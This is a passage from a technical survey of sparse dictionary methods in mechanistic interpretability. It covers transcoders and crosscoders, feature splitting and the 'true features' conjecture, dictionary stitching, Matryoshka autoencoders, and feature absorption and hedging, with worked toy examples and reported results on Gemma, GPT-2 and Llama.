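Here $\sigma$ is ReLU or a similar function. If attention is held fixed, the direct connection from an earlier transcoder latent to a later one is linear, and its strength is the dot product of the earlier latent's decoder direction and the later latent's encoder direction. This restores some of the convenience of reading effects from weights. On models with 120 million to 1.4 billion parameters, Dunefsky found transcoders at least as sparse, faithful and interpretable as sparse autoencoders.

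A skip transcoder adds a linear term, $W_{\text{skip}}\,x$, to the prediction. This term accounts for whatever the MLP only passes along or rotates, so the latents can describe the rest. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) reports that skip transcoders offer a better trade-off than sparse autoencoders between the interpretability of the latents and damage to the model's predictions. In Gemma 3, the linear term improved reconstruction at the same L0.

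Neither kind of transcoder combines the two halves of the French feature, because each is still confined to one layer. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced the crosscoder, which trains one set of latents on several layers at once. Each latent adds up evidence from all the layers and has a separate decoder direction for each:

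$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_l W_e^l\, a^l + b_e\Big), \qquad \hat{a}^l = W_d^l f + b_d^l$$

where $a^l$ is the activation vector at layer $l$. A crosscoder also removes duplicates. Imagine that two features are present in five successive layers, and that the model combines them into a third feature that is present in the last three. Separate dictionaries need 5 + 5 + 3 = 13 latents to describe this, and an ideal crosscoder needs three.

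In an 18-layer model, a crosscoder had a much lower loss than 18 separate autoencoders with the same total number of latents, but took about twice as much computation to reach a given loss. Most of its latents were strongest in one layer and faded gradually in the layers around it, and their directions changed substantially from layer to layer. Lindsey and colleagues found this pattern consistent with cross-layer superposition, but it might also have arisen because one layer produced a feature and the next only amplified it.

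Later work weakens that evidence. *fmxcoders* (2026) found that standard crosscoders learn mostly single-layer latents. Their decoder weights are spread evenly across layers, but by the paper's new measure, only one or two layers on average drive each latent's activation. The paper's redesigned crosscoder, which hides random layers during training and restricts the form of the weights, reduced reconstruction error by 25–50% in four open models. It also detected known properties better than separate autoencoders, which had outperformed standard crosscoders.

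A standard crosscoder can also use later layers to reconstruct earlier ones, which reverses the direction of computation. Weakly causal crosscoders prevent this by having each latent read from one layer and reconstruct only that layer and later ones. In a cross-layer transcoder, each latent reads the residual stream at one layer and helps predict the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. One latent can then account for both halves of the French feature.

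These extra connections require many more decoder weights. With $n$ layers, the latents that read from the first layer need $n$ sets of decoder weights, those that read from the second need $n-1$, and so on, for a total of $n(n+1)/2$. A 20-layer model needs 210 sets, compared with 20 for ordinary transcoders, and a 40-layer model needs 820. McDougall and colleagues made computation grow roughly linearly with the number of layers by skipping inactive latents, but the number of parameters still grew with the square. They trained cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest Gemma 3 models, with 270 million and 1 billion parameters. For each of the five sizes, they trained a crosscoder covering four layers.

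### Latents compared with single neurons

All of this effort is worthwhile only if latents provide something that neurons don't. A residual-stream latent might simply track one neuron in an earlier layer, and researchers could then have examined that neuron directly. Templeton and colleagues tested this by correlating a random sample of latents from their dictionary of one million with every neuron in the preceding layers. For 82% of the latents, the best-matching neuron had a correlation of 0.3 or less. The researchers also inspected a random set of these pairs by hand and found almost no resemblance in meaning. The result agreed with what Bricken and colleagues had found for individual latents in the one-layer model.

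In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) examined 13 openly available transcoders and found many latents whose encoder and decoder directions both closely match those of one neuron. In late layers of the Gemma 3 models, such latents make up 5.9% of the dictionary at 1 billion parameters and 37.1% at 27 billion. They fire much more often than other latents, accounting for 57.9% of all latent activations in the smaller model and 82.8% in the larger one.

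The two findings are compatible. Templeton and colleagues counted latents, whereas the highest figures for transcoders are shares of activations. They also looked no further than the middle of Sonnet, and matches with neurons are rare in early layers and become common only about halfway through. A matching latent fires on roughly a third of the tokens that activate its neuron, so the correlation between them may be low even when their weights agree.

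Shabalin and Piotrowski also kept only the most active neurons on each token and trained a linear correction for the layer's output. This left the model's predictions closer to the original than transcoders did, although the reconstruction was worse. Neurons were about as interpretable as transcoder latents when strongly active, but less so over their full range of activation. They also missed specific word pairs. In a sample of 1,500 two-word phrases, the best transcoder latent activated most strongly on the phrase itself 75.6% of the time, while the best neuron almost never did. Late MLP neurons are a better starting point than the one-layer study suggested, but they don't replace a dictionary when the features of interest are narrow.

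### How far circuits of latents can be trusted

Researchers use transcoder latents as the nodes of attribution graphs. McDougall and colleagues found that cross-layer transcoders give sparser graphs than single-layer ones, in that fewer latents account for a given share of the total influence. Their published comparison uses one prompt in the 1-billion-parameter model. Single-layer transcoders remain a practical alternative, and *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) used them to trace circuits in Qwen-3, a family of open models.

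A graph may be sparser because it leaves out steps in the model's computation. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this in a toy model whose true computation is known. Suppose layer 1 computes whether two conditions hold, and layer 2 combines the result with a third condition. A cross-layer transcoder could instead have a latent in layer 1 that detects all three conditions and writes the result straight into layer 2's output. The output would be correct, but the graph would show one step where the model takes two. The study found that common sparsity penalties can encourage such shortcuts. In its preliminary tests on language models, single-layer and cross-layer transcoders sometimes implied sharply different circuits for the same behaviour.

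Single-layer transcoders can be unfaithful too, in that they can predict an MLP's output well without computing it the same way. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared how a transcoder and the real MLP respond to small changes in their input, and found that the two agreed mainly through the latents that match neurons.

In a deep model, only latents in the last MLP still have an exact link to the output. For earlier layers this link probably can't be recovered, because a latent's effect depends on what later layers do with it on that prompt, which better dictionaries can't change. Weights between transcoder latents provide part of what the link offered, but they omit changes in attention and include interference between unrelated features. The one-layer study could also cover all of the model's MLP computation with a single dictionary. Cross-layer transcoders try to do the same for deep models,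 but the resources they need and their shortcuts have so far prevented this for large models.

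## Feature splitting and feature families

Besides adding new latents, a larger dictionary often has several more specific latents in place of one from a smaller dictionary. Bricken and colleagues named this replacement feature splitting. The more specific latents have directions close to the original's, and together they fire on roughly the same text. Latents related in this way form a family.

Two other changes can look much like feature splitting. A new latent may represent something that no latent in the small dictionary covered, or several latents may duplicate one another, firing on the same text with the same effect. Distinguishing these cases requires comparing what the latents fire on, how they affect the model's predictions, and how much they improve the reconstruction, not just counting them.

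### From one latent to many

The one-layer study compared dictionaries of 512, 4,096 and 16,384 latents. The smallest had one latent for base64, the next had three, and the widest had many more. One of the three was for digits and another, closely aligned with it, was for other characters, although all three had at first looked like duplicates. Distinguishing digits from other characters helps predict the next token because the tokenizer merges neighbouring digits into one token, so a digit token in base64 is normally followed by a non-digit.

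The third latent had no obvious rule, but it responded strongly to "ICAgICAg", which is base64 for six spaces. Following this clue, Bricken and colleagues decoded the latent's top examples and found stretches of readable text, which they did not find in the top examples of the other two latents. Nobody had been looking for a latent that distinguishes encoded text from other encoded data.

Splitting was less tidy in mathematics and physics, where the smallest dictionary had three latents for tokens in technical writing. The researchers traced their descendants by linking pairs of latents whose activations had a cosine similarity above about 0.4, measured on tokens where at least one of the pair fired. The links did not form a tree, because latents at one width both split and merged to form latents at the next. As the latents' activations became more specific, so did their predictions. The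 general latent for "the" in mathematical prose favours "denominator" and "theorem" as the next word, while one of its relatives in the widest dictionary favours "quotient" and "subgroup", and another favours "dataset" and "classifier".

Splitting also seemed to explain why many of the strongest latents in small dictionaries fire on a single token wherever it occurs, such as a "P" that begins a longer word. These latents were odd because a model can learn which tokens tend to follow "P" without using MLP neurons. Inspecting wider dictionaries by hand, Bricken and colleagues found many "P" latents that fire in different contexts and have different effects. The single latent in the smaller dictionary apparently combined these.

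Templeton and colleagues saw the same thing in Claude 3 Sonnet. A San Francisco latent in the dictionary of 1 million splits into two latents in the dictionary of 4 million and eleven in the dictionary of 34 million. In the same neighbourhood, the two larger dictionaries also have a group of earthquake latents that didn't split from any latent in the smallest, where even the nearest latents seem unrelated. These latents cover a new concept, and whether a dictionary covers a concept depends largely on how common it is in the training text. We can't tell from one neighbourhood how often larger dictionaries split existing latents and how often they cover new concepts.

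### The "true features" conjecture

In 2023 Bricken and colleagues offered an explanation of splitting that has three parts:

1. There is an idealised set of features that dictionary learning would return if the dictionary had unlimited width.
2. Many of these "true features" sit in tight clusters, because features that call for similar predictions have similar directions.
3. A dictionary with too few latents returns latents that cover about the same territory as the clusters but are less specific.

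If this is right, a dictionary's exact width matters less than feared, and a small dictionary is a usable summary of a large model. It would also explain the odd latents as clusters that have not yet split into separate latents.

The clustering in the second part is well documented, although wide dictionaries may create some of it themselves. The first part is the hardest to test, since nobody can train an unlimited dictionary. It is possible to work out what the training loss would reward, though. The extreme case of splitting is Gao and colleagues' infinitely wide dictionary, with its one active latent per token. The L1 penalty favours it too. If the decoder columns have length 1, the reconstruction is perfect and the bias is zero, then

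$$\sum_i f_i = \sum_i \lVert f_i d_i \rVert \;\ge\; \Big\lVert \sum_i f_i d_i \Big\rVert = \lVert x \rVert$$

The two sides are equal only when every active latent points in exactly the same direction as $x$. The penalty therefore keeps falling as latents become more tailored to individual inputs, even if they no longer match the features the model uses.

Till (2024), in *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?*, doubts that an autoencoder with one hidden layer could reach this limit. A latent with a threshold just below 1 fires on an input of length 1 in its own direction, but it also fires on an input of length 3 that is 60° away, because that input's component along the latent's direction is 1.5. Unless all inputs have the same length, many latents would fire at once. This objection applies to ReLU dictionaries but not to a dictionary that keeps only the largest activation on each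 token, since only the best-aligned latent then stays active.

A commenter on Till's post argued that the limit may have little bearing on dictionaries anyone will train, because it needs exponentially many latents. The commenter added that splitting a feature into too many pieces does less harm than leaving several features mixed together. Till mostly agreed, but replied that the surplus latents can crowd out rare features.

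### Why the loss rewards splitting at ordinary widths

Till's main argument is that training a sparse dictionary can favour learning combinations of features. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, illustrate this with a model that represents three colours and three shapes. We assume that the six directions are perpendicular and have length 1, and that every input is one coloured shape.

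| Dictionary | Latents | Active per input | Squared error | Sum of activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One latent per colour and per shape | 6 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| One latent per combination | 9 | 1 | 0 | √2 ≈ 1.41 |

The wider dictionary has the lower loss, although the model has only six features. It also looks like a typical case of splitting, because "blue circle", "blue square" and "blue triangle" latents have replaced a "blue" latent. Since "blue square" comes from both "square" and "blue", the family shows merging as well as splitting, as Bricken and colleagues found among the mathematics latents.

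Till interprets the more specific latents in the one-layer results as combinations of features. Suppose the model has separate features for the token "the", for mathematical prose and for topology. A narrow dictionary might have a latent that combines the first two, and a wider one could have a latent that combines all three. The latents would grow more specific with width and lie close together because they share a component, even if the model had no feature for "the" in topology texts. Their more specific predictions don't show whether the model has such a feature, because a latent's effect on the output of a one-layer model is very nearly linear, so a combined latent adds up the effects of its parts.

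The same arithmetic explains crowding out. Suppose $\lambda = 0.1$ and a dictionary has only three latents for three features, two of which are common and often occur together. Using the third latent for the common pair lowers the loss by about 0.1 × (2 − √2) ≈ 0.06 each time the pair occurs. Leaving out the third feature raises the loss by about 0.9 each time that feature occurs, because it adds a squared error of 1 but avoids a penalty of 0.1. The combination therefore gives a lower total loss once the pair is more than about 15 times as common as the third feature.

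*Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2025) gives a starker example, which Shi and colleagues describe in detail. The data come from two round clouds of points in 100 dimensions, so there are two features by construction. A dictionary of 1,000 latents, built at random without training, has a lower combined loss than the best possible dictionary of two, for every penalty weight up to about 7. The extra latents capture random scatter within each cloud, which isn't a meaningful feature. The example proves that splitting can happen without finer features behind it, but not that this happened to Sonnet's San Francisco latent.

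Any rule that rewards having fewer active latents would favour nine combinations over six parts, so the L1 penalty is not the only cause of splitting. EleutherAI's *SAE seed similarity* cites a 2024 benchmark in which dictionaries that limit the number of active latents by other means split features more than those trained with L1.

Till proposed a direct test that penalises decoder directions for lying close together. If true features are tightly clustered, forcing the latents apart should badly damage the reconstruction. One reader tried it on a one-layer model with 8,192 latents, and the reconstruction score fell only from 0.846 to 0.828 with about the same number of active latents. This result favours Till's reading, but it comes from a single quick run, and the directions still overlapped somewhat afterwards.

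### Stitching dictionaries together

Leask and colleagues asked whether the units of a dictionary could be canonical, which they define as unique, complete and atomic (not divisible into smaller parts). To test completeness, they added the contribution of a latent from a larger dictionary to a smaller dictionary's reconstruction and measured the error. The error falls if the smaller dictionary lacked the latent's information. If the information was already there, the reconstruction includes it twice and overshoots.

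Trying every combination of latents would take far too long, so the researchers sort the larger dictionary's latents by their highest cosine similarity to any decoder direction in the smaller one. *Stitching SAEs of different sizes* (Bussmann and Leask, 2024), an early report on the method, gives the counts for two dictionaries of GPT-2 small, with 768 and 1,536 latents. Bussmann and Leask added each latent of the larger dictionary to the smaller one separately.

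| Highest similarity to the smaller dictionary | Latents | Error fell | Error rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 or less ("novel") | 657 | 628 | 29 |
| Above 0.7 ("reconstruction") | 879 | 281 | 598 |

Nearly all the dissimilar latents improved the reconstruction, and adding the whole group at once reduced the squared error by almost 10%. One of them fires on "make sure", and even the most similar latents in the smaller dictionary have a similarity to it of only about 0.3. Such latents correspond to the earthquake features in Sonnet. The similar group contains the split latents and the near-copies, and most of those made the reconstruction worse.

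The boundary between novel and similar latents is not sharp. Almost a third of the similar latents also reduced the error, and Bussmann and Leask call the threshold somewhat arbitrary. A cut-off of 0.4 worked better for two Gemma 2 dictionaries. By the 0.7 rule, 43% of the latents in this pair are novel, although their summary figure is about 35%. Retraining alone produces less novelty. When Leask and colleagues compared two dictionaries of equal width, 94% of the latents had a match above 0.7.

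The researchers then linked each latent in the larger dictionary to every latent in the smaller one above the threshold. Each connected group is a family, and they could replace its latents from the smaller dictionary with those from the larger one. By adding novel latents and then swapping families, they turned a dictionary of 768 latents step by step into one of 12,288. The swaps almost always lowered L0, so the larger dictionary's version of a family carries much the same information with fewer active latents. This would be expected if the pressure for sparsity drives splitting.

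These results weaken the idea that a small dictionary is a coarse but complete summary, since the "make sure" latent shows that it can miss whole topics. *Feature Hedging* (2025) adds that a dictionary with fewer latents than there are features merges parts of correlated features, which distorts its latents. The choice of width also matters more than Bricken and colleagues hoped. When Leask and colleagues used single latents to classify text on eight benchmark datasets, accuracy changed with width in a different way on each. They advise trying several widths for any given task.

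### Dictionaries of dictionaries

Some latents in the larger dictionaries were close to several latents in the smaller one, as would be expected if they were combinations of those latents. To test whether such latents could be decomposed, Leask and colleagues trained a second sparse autoencoder, which they call a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 decoder directions of a GPT-2 dictionary. The meta-SAE had 2,304 latents, called meta-latents, used about four of them for each direction, and explained 55.47% of the variance.

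Many of the decompositions make sense. A latent for Albert Einstein breaks down into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German things, electricity and words that begin with a capital E. One for the Android operating system breaks down into meta-latents for mobile phones, operating systems and, less expectedly, Californian cities. To check this, the researchers gave GPT-4o-mini the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents and asked it to pick the matching latent from five options. It chose correctly for 73% of 1,000 latents, compared with 20% expected from guessing.

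The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary dictionary of similar width. When Leask and colleagues replaced each meta-latent's direction with the nearest one from such a dictionary and retrained the encoder, reconstruction got only slightly worse. So a wide dictionary's latents are, to a fair degree, mixtures of a narrow dictionary's latents.

It remains unclear whether these latents are mixtures inside the language model. If the model had a genuine Einstein feature stored near its features for other scientists, as the clustering of related features would suggest, the meta-dictionary would still extract the shared "scientist" component. Shi and colleagues point out that the meta-dictionary reconstructs decoder weights without testing activations or the effect of an intervention. It also leaves nearly half the variance unexplained, and the study covers only two small models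 and no dictionary near the size of Sonnet's. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist, but they do show that a latent in a wide dictionary can't be assumed to be indivisible because it has a crisp description.

### Keeping the general latents

Splitting has a practical cost even if the specific latents are good ones. *Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, a post from December 2024, calls it fragmentation: an idea such as "female names" has its own latent in a small dictionary and shatters into many narrow ones in a large dictionary, which hides something real about the model. The proposed remedy takes its name from Russian nesting dolls. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, put the latents in a fixed order and choose several cut-off points $M$. The first $m$ latents must reconstruct the input on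 their own for each cut-off $m$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m \in M} \lVert x - \hat{x}_{1:m} \rVert^2$$

Here $\hat{x}_{1:m}$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents. The full loss also has a small term that discourages latents that never fire.

A small calculation shows why this favours general latents early in the order. Suppose commas, full stops and question marks are equally common, and each is represented by the sum of a shared "punctuation" direction and a direction of its own, all of length 1 and at right angles. An ordinary dictionary can represent them without error using three specific latents, one active at a time, so it doesn't need a general one. Now suppose the shortest prefix has room for only one latent. If that latent fires only on commas, the squared error is 0 on commas and 2 on each of the other marks, or 4/3 on average. If it fires on all three marks and points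 to their average, the error is 2/3 on each, so the general latent is the better choice. It also can't be turned off when later latents are added, because all the prefixes share one set of activations.

Bussmann and colleagues trained Matryoshka dictionaries on activations from the middle of Gemma 2 2B, with 65,536 latents and prefixes of 2,048, 6,144, 14,336 and 30,720. To measure splitting, they counted how many latents it took to recognise a word's first letter, adding latents as long as each one clearly improved the result. With 40 latents active per token, the Matryoshka dictionary needed one latent per letter on average, while a comparable standard dictionary needed three. Its decoder directions were also less similar to one another. However, it explained 70% of the variance instead of 72%, and training took about 50% longer.

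The loss in explained variance is modest and expected, since the method prevents some of the efficiency gains that come from splitting. Bussmann and colleagues tested widths of about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000. As width increased, their dictionaries held steady or improved on almost every test, while the other designs often got worse. *A Bunch of Matryoshka SAEs* has since released such dictionaries for every residual-stream layer of two Gemma 2 models and the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3.

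Shi and colleagues note that the nested prefixes impose an order from general to specific, whether or not the model uses one. The resulting hierarchy is therefore not evidence of how Gemma organizes its features. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adds that the method doesn't guarantee the same general latents across training runs or sparsity levels.

### Measuring what splits

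In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries on data generated from a known set of features, and the dictionaries recovered only 9% of those features. This does not refute the conjecture, which concerns unlimited width, but it gives little reason to trust that dictionaries of practical size are approaching a true set.

The latents in a family may also be pieces of one feature that needs several dimensions. A comment on the stitching report suggests checking whether the latents fire together. If three latents descended from one seldom fire on the same token, they are alternatives, like species within a genus. If they usually fire in mixtures, they are more like red, green and blue, which together describe a continuous space of colours.

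Shi and colleagues review a 2026 study by Bhalla and colleagues that used five dictionary designs to examine continuous properties in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. For properties such as calendar years, the variance explained kept rising as the researchers allowed more latents, well past the number of dimensions that the property occupies. Most of the dictionaries had some latents for a year's last digit and others for its decade, each covering a local patch. Splitting occurs here because the dictionary uses straight directions to approximate a curved feature, not because the feature is made up of finer ones. The study also found that similarity between decoder directions, the usual basis for assembling families, failed to separate the groups for colours, days and temperatures, while statistics on which latents fire together did separate them.

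Researchers have found feature splitting wherever they have looked for it, from the one-layer model to GPT-2, Gemma and Sonnet. Explaining it would require intervening on the individual members of a family to see whether the language model uses them differently. Makelov and colleagues found an obvious candidate for this test in GPT-2 small, where a binary distinction about a name's position is spread over at least ten latents, each active on a small and seemingly arbitrary set of prompts. In their 2026 survey, Shi and colleagues found no study establishing that these latents have distinct roles. Without such evidence, the 2023 account of splitting as a gradual approach to the model's true features remains a conjecture, and the pressure for sparsity offers another explanation for many of the same observations.

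## Feature absorption and hedging

When a wider dictionary splits a general latent, the general latent sometimes remains but stops firing on cases that a more specific latent covers. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) named this fault feature absorption and documented it in the Gemma Scope dictionaries.

The main example of absorption comes from a dictionary of about 16,000 latents at layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B. One latent seems to detect tokens that start with S, but it doesn't fire on "short". Instead, a different latent fires, which responds to "short", "SHORT" and other variants of the word. Its decoder direction contains a little of the "starts with S" direction. Its cosine similarity with a linear probe for the letter is 0.12, about a fifth of the general latent's, but it activates about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount of the "starts with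 S" direction.

The researchers then set latents to zero one at a time while the model named the first letter of "short". Zeroing the "short" latent had by far the largest effect on the answer. After they removed the "starts with S" component from that latent's direction, zeroing the latent had almost no effect. The reconstruction still contained the information about the letter, but it came from the wrong latent.

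Ordinary splitting is less harmful than absorption. The same family of dictionaries has separate latents for words starting with a capital L and words starting with a lowercase l, and a person can easily find both and use them together. With absorption, nothing about the general latent suggests which words it will miss.

### Why training rewards absorption

Let $s$ be the "starts with S" direction and $w$ the direction for everything else about the word "short". They are perpendicular unit vectors. For simplicity, we represent "sand" by $s$ alone and "short" by $s + w$. The first dictionary has one latent for $s$ and one for $w$. In the second dictionary, the first latent still has decoder direction $s$, but its encoder row is $s - w$, and the second latent has the merged decoder direction $(s + w)/\sqrt{2}$.

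| Input | Separate latents | L1 cost | Absorbing latents | L1 cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "sand" | 1, 0 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| "short" | 1, 1 | 2 | 0, 1.41 | 1.41 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct both words perfectly, but the absorbing one has a lower penalty whenever "short" occurs. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) give the general form of this argument in *C²R*. In Chanin and colleagues' proof, the merged column can grow to length 1.41, so its activation is only 1 and the penalty falls from 2 to 1.

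The number of active latents also falls from two to one, and Chanin and colleagues found absorption even in a dictionary they trained on artificial data with a limit on that number instead of an L1 penalty. The gap is in the encoder, and the general latent's decoder direction is still exactly $s$, so a researcher who inspects only the decoder will see nothing wrong.

Absorption requires a hierarchy, in which a child feature such as "short" occurs only when its parent, "starts with S", does too. Chanin and colleagues trained a dictionary with four latents on four independent features, and it recovered all of them. When they made one feature occur only alongside another, the dictionary absorbed the parent into the child's latent but still recovered the two unrelated features.

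Absorption can also be partial. A merged latent contains parent and child in a fixed ratio, so it can't reproduce inputs in which their strengths vary separately. When the researchers varied the parent's strength, the parent's own latent fired weakly as a correction. It fired at 0.22 instead of 1 when both features were at full strength, and switched off when the parent's strength fell to 0.75.

The proof covers one family of encoder and decoder weights. Shi and colleagues point out that it doesn't show that the best possible dictionary absorbs. Other theoretical work suggests that absorption is hard to avoid in practice. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) shows that hierarchies create partial minima, where training can settle even though better solutions exist. According to *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026), dictionary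 learning reliably keeps features when switching one off leaves the range of the others unchanged. A parent and child feature violate this condition because the child can't be active without the parent.

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* makes a more favorable prediction for very wide dictionaries. It predicts that a small dictionary has one latent for a whole family of features, a medium one has a latent for each parent-child combination but none for the parent itself, and a large enough one recovers the parent and every child. This prediction assumes that parents and children occur in the data at many combinations of strengths, which is also when merged latents reconstruct poorly.

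### Why the early studies missed it

Elhage and colleagues couldn't have found absorption in their toy networks because they trained no dictionaries. Bricken and colleagues trained theirs with an L1 penalty and on text full of nested properties, so absorption probably occurred in the one-layer model too, but their checks were poorly suited to finding it.

Precision is the share of a latent's activations that fit its description. Recall is the share of fitting cases on which it fires. A latent that fires on 950 of 1,000 words that start with S, and on nothing else, has 100% precision and 95% recall. Researchers choose top examples from tokens on which the latent fires, so all of its top examples are correct and the other 50 words can't appear among them. Chanin and colleagues note that most earlier work relied on top examples, and that more rigorous studies, including those of the one-layer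 model and Sonnet, measured precision but seldom recall.

Measuring recall requires a list of cases that doesn't depend on the dictionary. Spelling makes such a list easy to build, since anyone can sort a vocabulary by first letter.

### How common absorption is

Chanin and colleagues trained a linear probe for each letter on Gemma 2 2B's residual stream and looked for the latents that best matched each probe. They tested all the Gemma Scope residual-stream dictionaries with about 16,000 or 65,000 latents, and their own dictionaries for Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. They counted a word as a case of absorption when the probe classified the letter correctly, all the main latents for that letter were off, and one other latent pointing partly in the probe's direction had a clearly dominant effect on the model's answer. The absorption rate is the number of such cases divided by the number of words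 the probe classified correctly.

Every dictionary tested had some absorption. Wider and sparser dictionaries had more, and rates varied widely between letters. The measured rates are probably too low, because the test doesn't count partial absorption or cases where several latents share the parent's direction. The test also works only up to layer 17, because after that attention has moved the letter information to another token.

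Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, extended the test to later layers and to partial and shared absorption. Instead of removing latents, they measured how much of the probe direction each latent contributes to the reconstruction:

$$\text{absorption score} = \frac{\text{contribution of absorbing latents}}{\text{contribution of absorbing latents} + \text{contribution of main latents}}$$

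The score is zero for words that don't meet the test's conditions for absorption, and the final score is the average over all words the probe classifies correctly.

Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 dictionaries of seven designs, with about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents, on Gemma 2 2B and the much smaller Pythia-160M. In Gemma, wider dictionaries preserved the model's predictions better and had latents that a language model could describe more accurately. But absorption got worse with width in every design, though only slightly in Matryoshka dictionaries, whose nested prefixes must each reconstruct the input. The public Gemma Scope dictionaries showed the same pattern from 16,000 to 1 million latents, in both the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter models. These results do not yet show the recovery that *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* predicts, although a million latents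 may still count as medium width.

Karvonen and colleagues gave their wide dictionaries no more training data than their narrow ones, so the wide ones may have been undertrained. This is less likely to be the whole explanation, because when Jin and colleagues doubled the training data for a standard dictionary of 65,536 latents, from 500 million to 1 billion tokens, its absorption score didn't fall. A more serious limitation is that all these measurements concern first letters. Absorption should also affect pairs such as "India" and "Asia" or "pig" and "mammal", but its frequency there could be quite different.

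### Hedging in narrow dictionaries

Using a narrower dictionary to reduce absorption can cause another problem, which *Feature Hedging* calls hedging. When a dictionary has too few latents for two correlated features, merging parts of both into one latent gives a lower squared error than representing one and ignoring the other.

The simplest case of hedging has one latent and two perpendicular features of length 1, a parent and a child. The parent occurs alone in 30% of inputs and with the child in 10%. If the latent points exactly at the parent, it misses the child, and the average squared error is 0.1. The best single direction is about (0.96, 0.29), where the second number is the component along the child, and it lowers the error to 0.07. A stronger L1 penalty doesn't remove the child's component, because the child never occurs without the parent and including it doesn't make the latent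 fire more often.

Hedging doesn't require a hierarchy. If two features are negatively correlated, the latent for one includes a negative amount of the other. A high enough L1 penalty can prevent hedging between weakly correlated features that also occur separately. In the paper's toy tests, a dictionary with a latent for each feature recovered both.

| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Pressure for sparsity | Squared reconstruction error |
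| Relation needed | One feature implies the other | Any correlation |
| Latents available | One for each feature | Too few |
| Effect on the general latent | Gaps in when it fires | Parts of other features mixed in |
| Where it appears | Encoder and decoder differ | Encoder and decoder change alike |
| Worse when the dictionary is | Wider | Narrower |

To measure hedging in language models, the paper adds 64 latents to a trained dictionary and continues training. If the old latents contained parts of the features that the new ones represent, their decoder directions should shift as they lose those parts. The paper measures how far the old directions move along the new ones, beyond what would be expected with random directions. In one case, a new latent responded to style sheets in web pages, and the old latent that changed most had tracked "rel", an HTML attribute often used to link to style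 sheets.

The paper tested dictionaries on Gemma 2 2B with widths from 128 to 65,536 latents. Hedging occurred at every width but was much more severe at 4,096 latents and below. The paper did not test wider dictionaries, but hedging probably affects them too, since they also lack latents for many rare features.

Absorption and hedging also limit Matryoshka training. Its inner prefixes are in effect narrow dictionaries, so they reduce absorption but hedge more. In a parent latent's encoder, absorption subtracts the child's direction and hedging adds it, so the two can cancel. *Feature Hedging* therefore gives the inner prefixes less weight in the loss. In a toy model with one parent and three children, a weight of 0.25 produced nearly perfect latents. On Gemma, dictionaries that gave each prefix about 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one outperformed standard and ordinary Matryoshka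 dictionaries on several tests, though not all. A single set of weights can't balance every family of features, because the right balance depends on how often each child occurs.

### Remedies proposed in 2026

Jin and colleagues attribute absorption to ordinary sparsity rules, which apply to each token separately. Their method, consistency regularisation, adds a penalty computed over a whole batch of tokens. The penalty pairs each latent with the one whose decoder direction is most similar. It adds the L2 norms of the two latents' activations over the batch, then multiplies the sum by the squared similarity of their directions.

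Suppose a batch has 84 words like "sand" and 16 occurrences of "short", with the same directions as before. Leaving out the similarity factor for now, the penalties are:

| | Separate latents | Absorbing latents |
|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | 100 + 16 = 116 | 84 + 22.6 = 106.6 |
| Batch penalty | √100 + √16 = 14 | √84 + √32 ≈ 14.8 |

The L1 penalty favours absorption, while the batch penalty favours separate latents. The similarity factor in the batch penalty strengthens this effect, because it is zero for perpendicular directions and ½ for the absorbing pair. Without that factor, the batch penalty would favour absorption in this example if the parent occurs with the child more often than alone. The paper's guarantee is conditional for a similar reason, and its condition held for 88.1% of the absorbing pairs the researchers checked.

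They compared their method with a standard dictionary, a Matryoshka dictionary and OrtSAE, a 2025 design that penalises similar decoder directions. All had 65,536 latents and averaged 100 active per token. The last column measures how well the reconstruction preserves the model's predictions when it replaces the real activations, with 1 as a perfect score.

| Dictionary | Absorption, Gemma 2 2B | Absorption, Llama 3 8B | Absorption, Qwen3 8B | Predictions preserved, Gemma 2 2B |
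|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.191 | 0.147 | 0.007 | 0.962 |
| OrtSAE | 0.082 | 0.098 | 0.003 | 0.962 |
| Consistency regularisation | 0.066 | 0.041 | 0.002 | 0.963 |
| Matryoshka | 0.036 | 0.035 | 0.003 | 0.960 |

Consistency regularisation removes about two thirds of the absorption in Gemma without harming the predictions. Matryoshka removes more but makes the predictions very slightly worse, so the case for consistency regularisation, the new method, depends on how much that small loss matters. Absorption also differs greatly between models. Even the standard dictionary has almost none in Qwen3, and the reason isn't clear from this comparison.

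The new method also has drawbacks. Doubling the strength of the penalty reduced absorption further but made the predictions worse. Jin and colleagues also acknowledge that the method may suppress distinct features whose directions are fairly similar. This could be a serious problem, because related features in language models seem to lie close together. A dictionary that pushes them apart could score well on absorption while representing the model less faithfully. The comparison also didn't include hedging.

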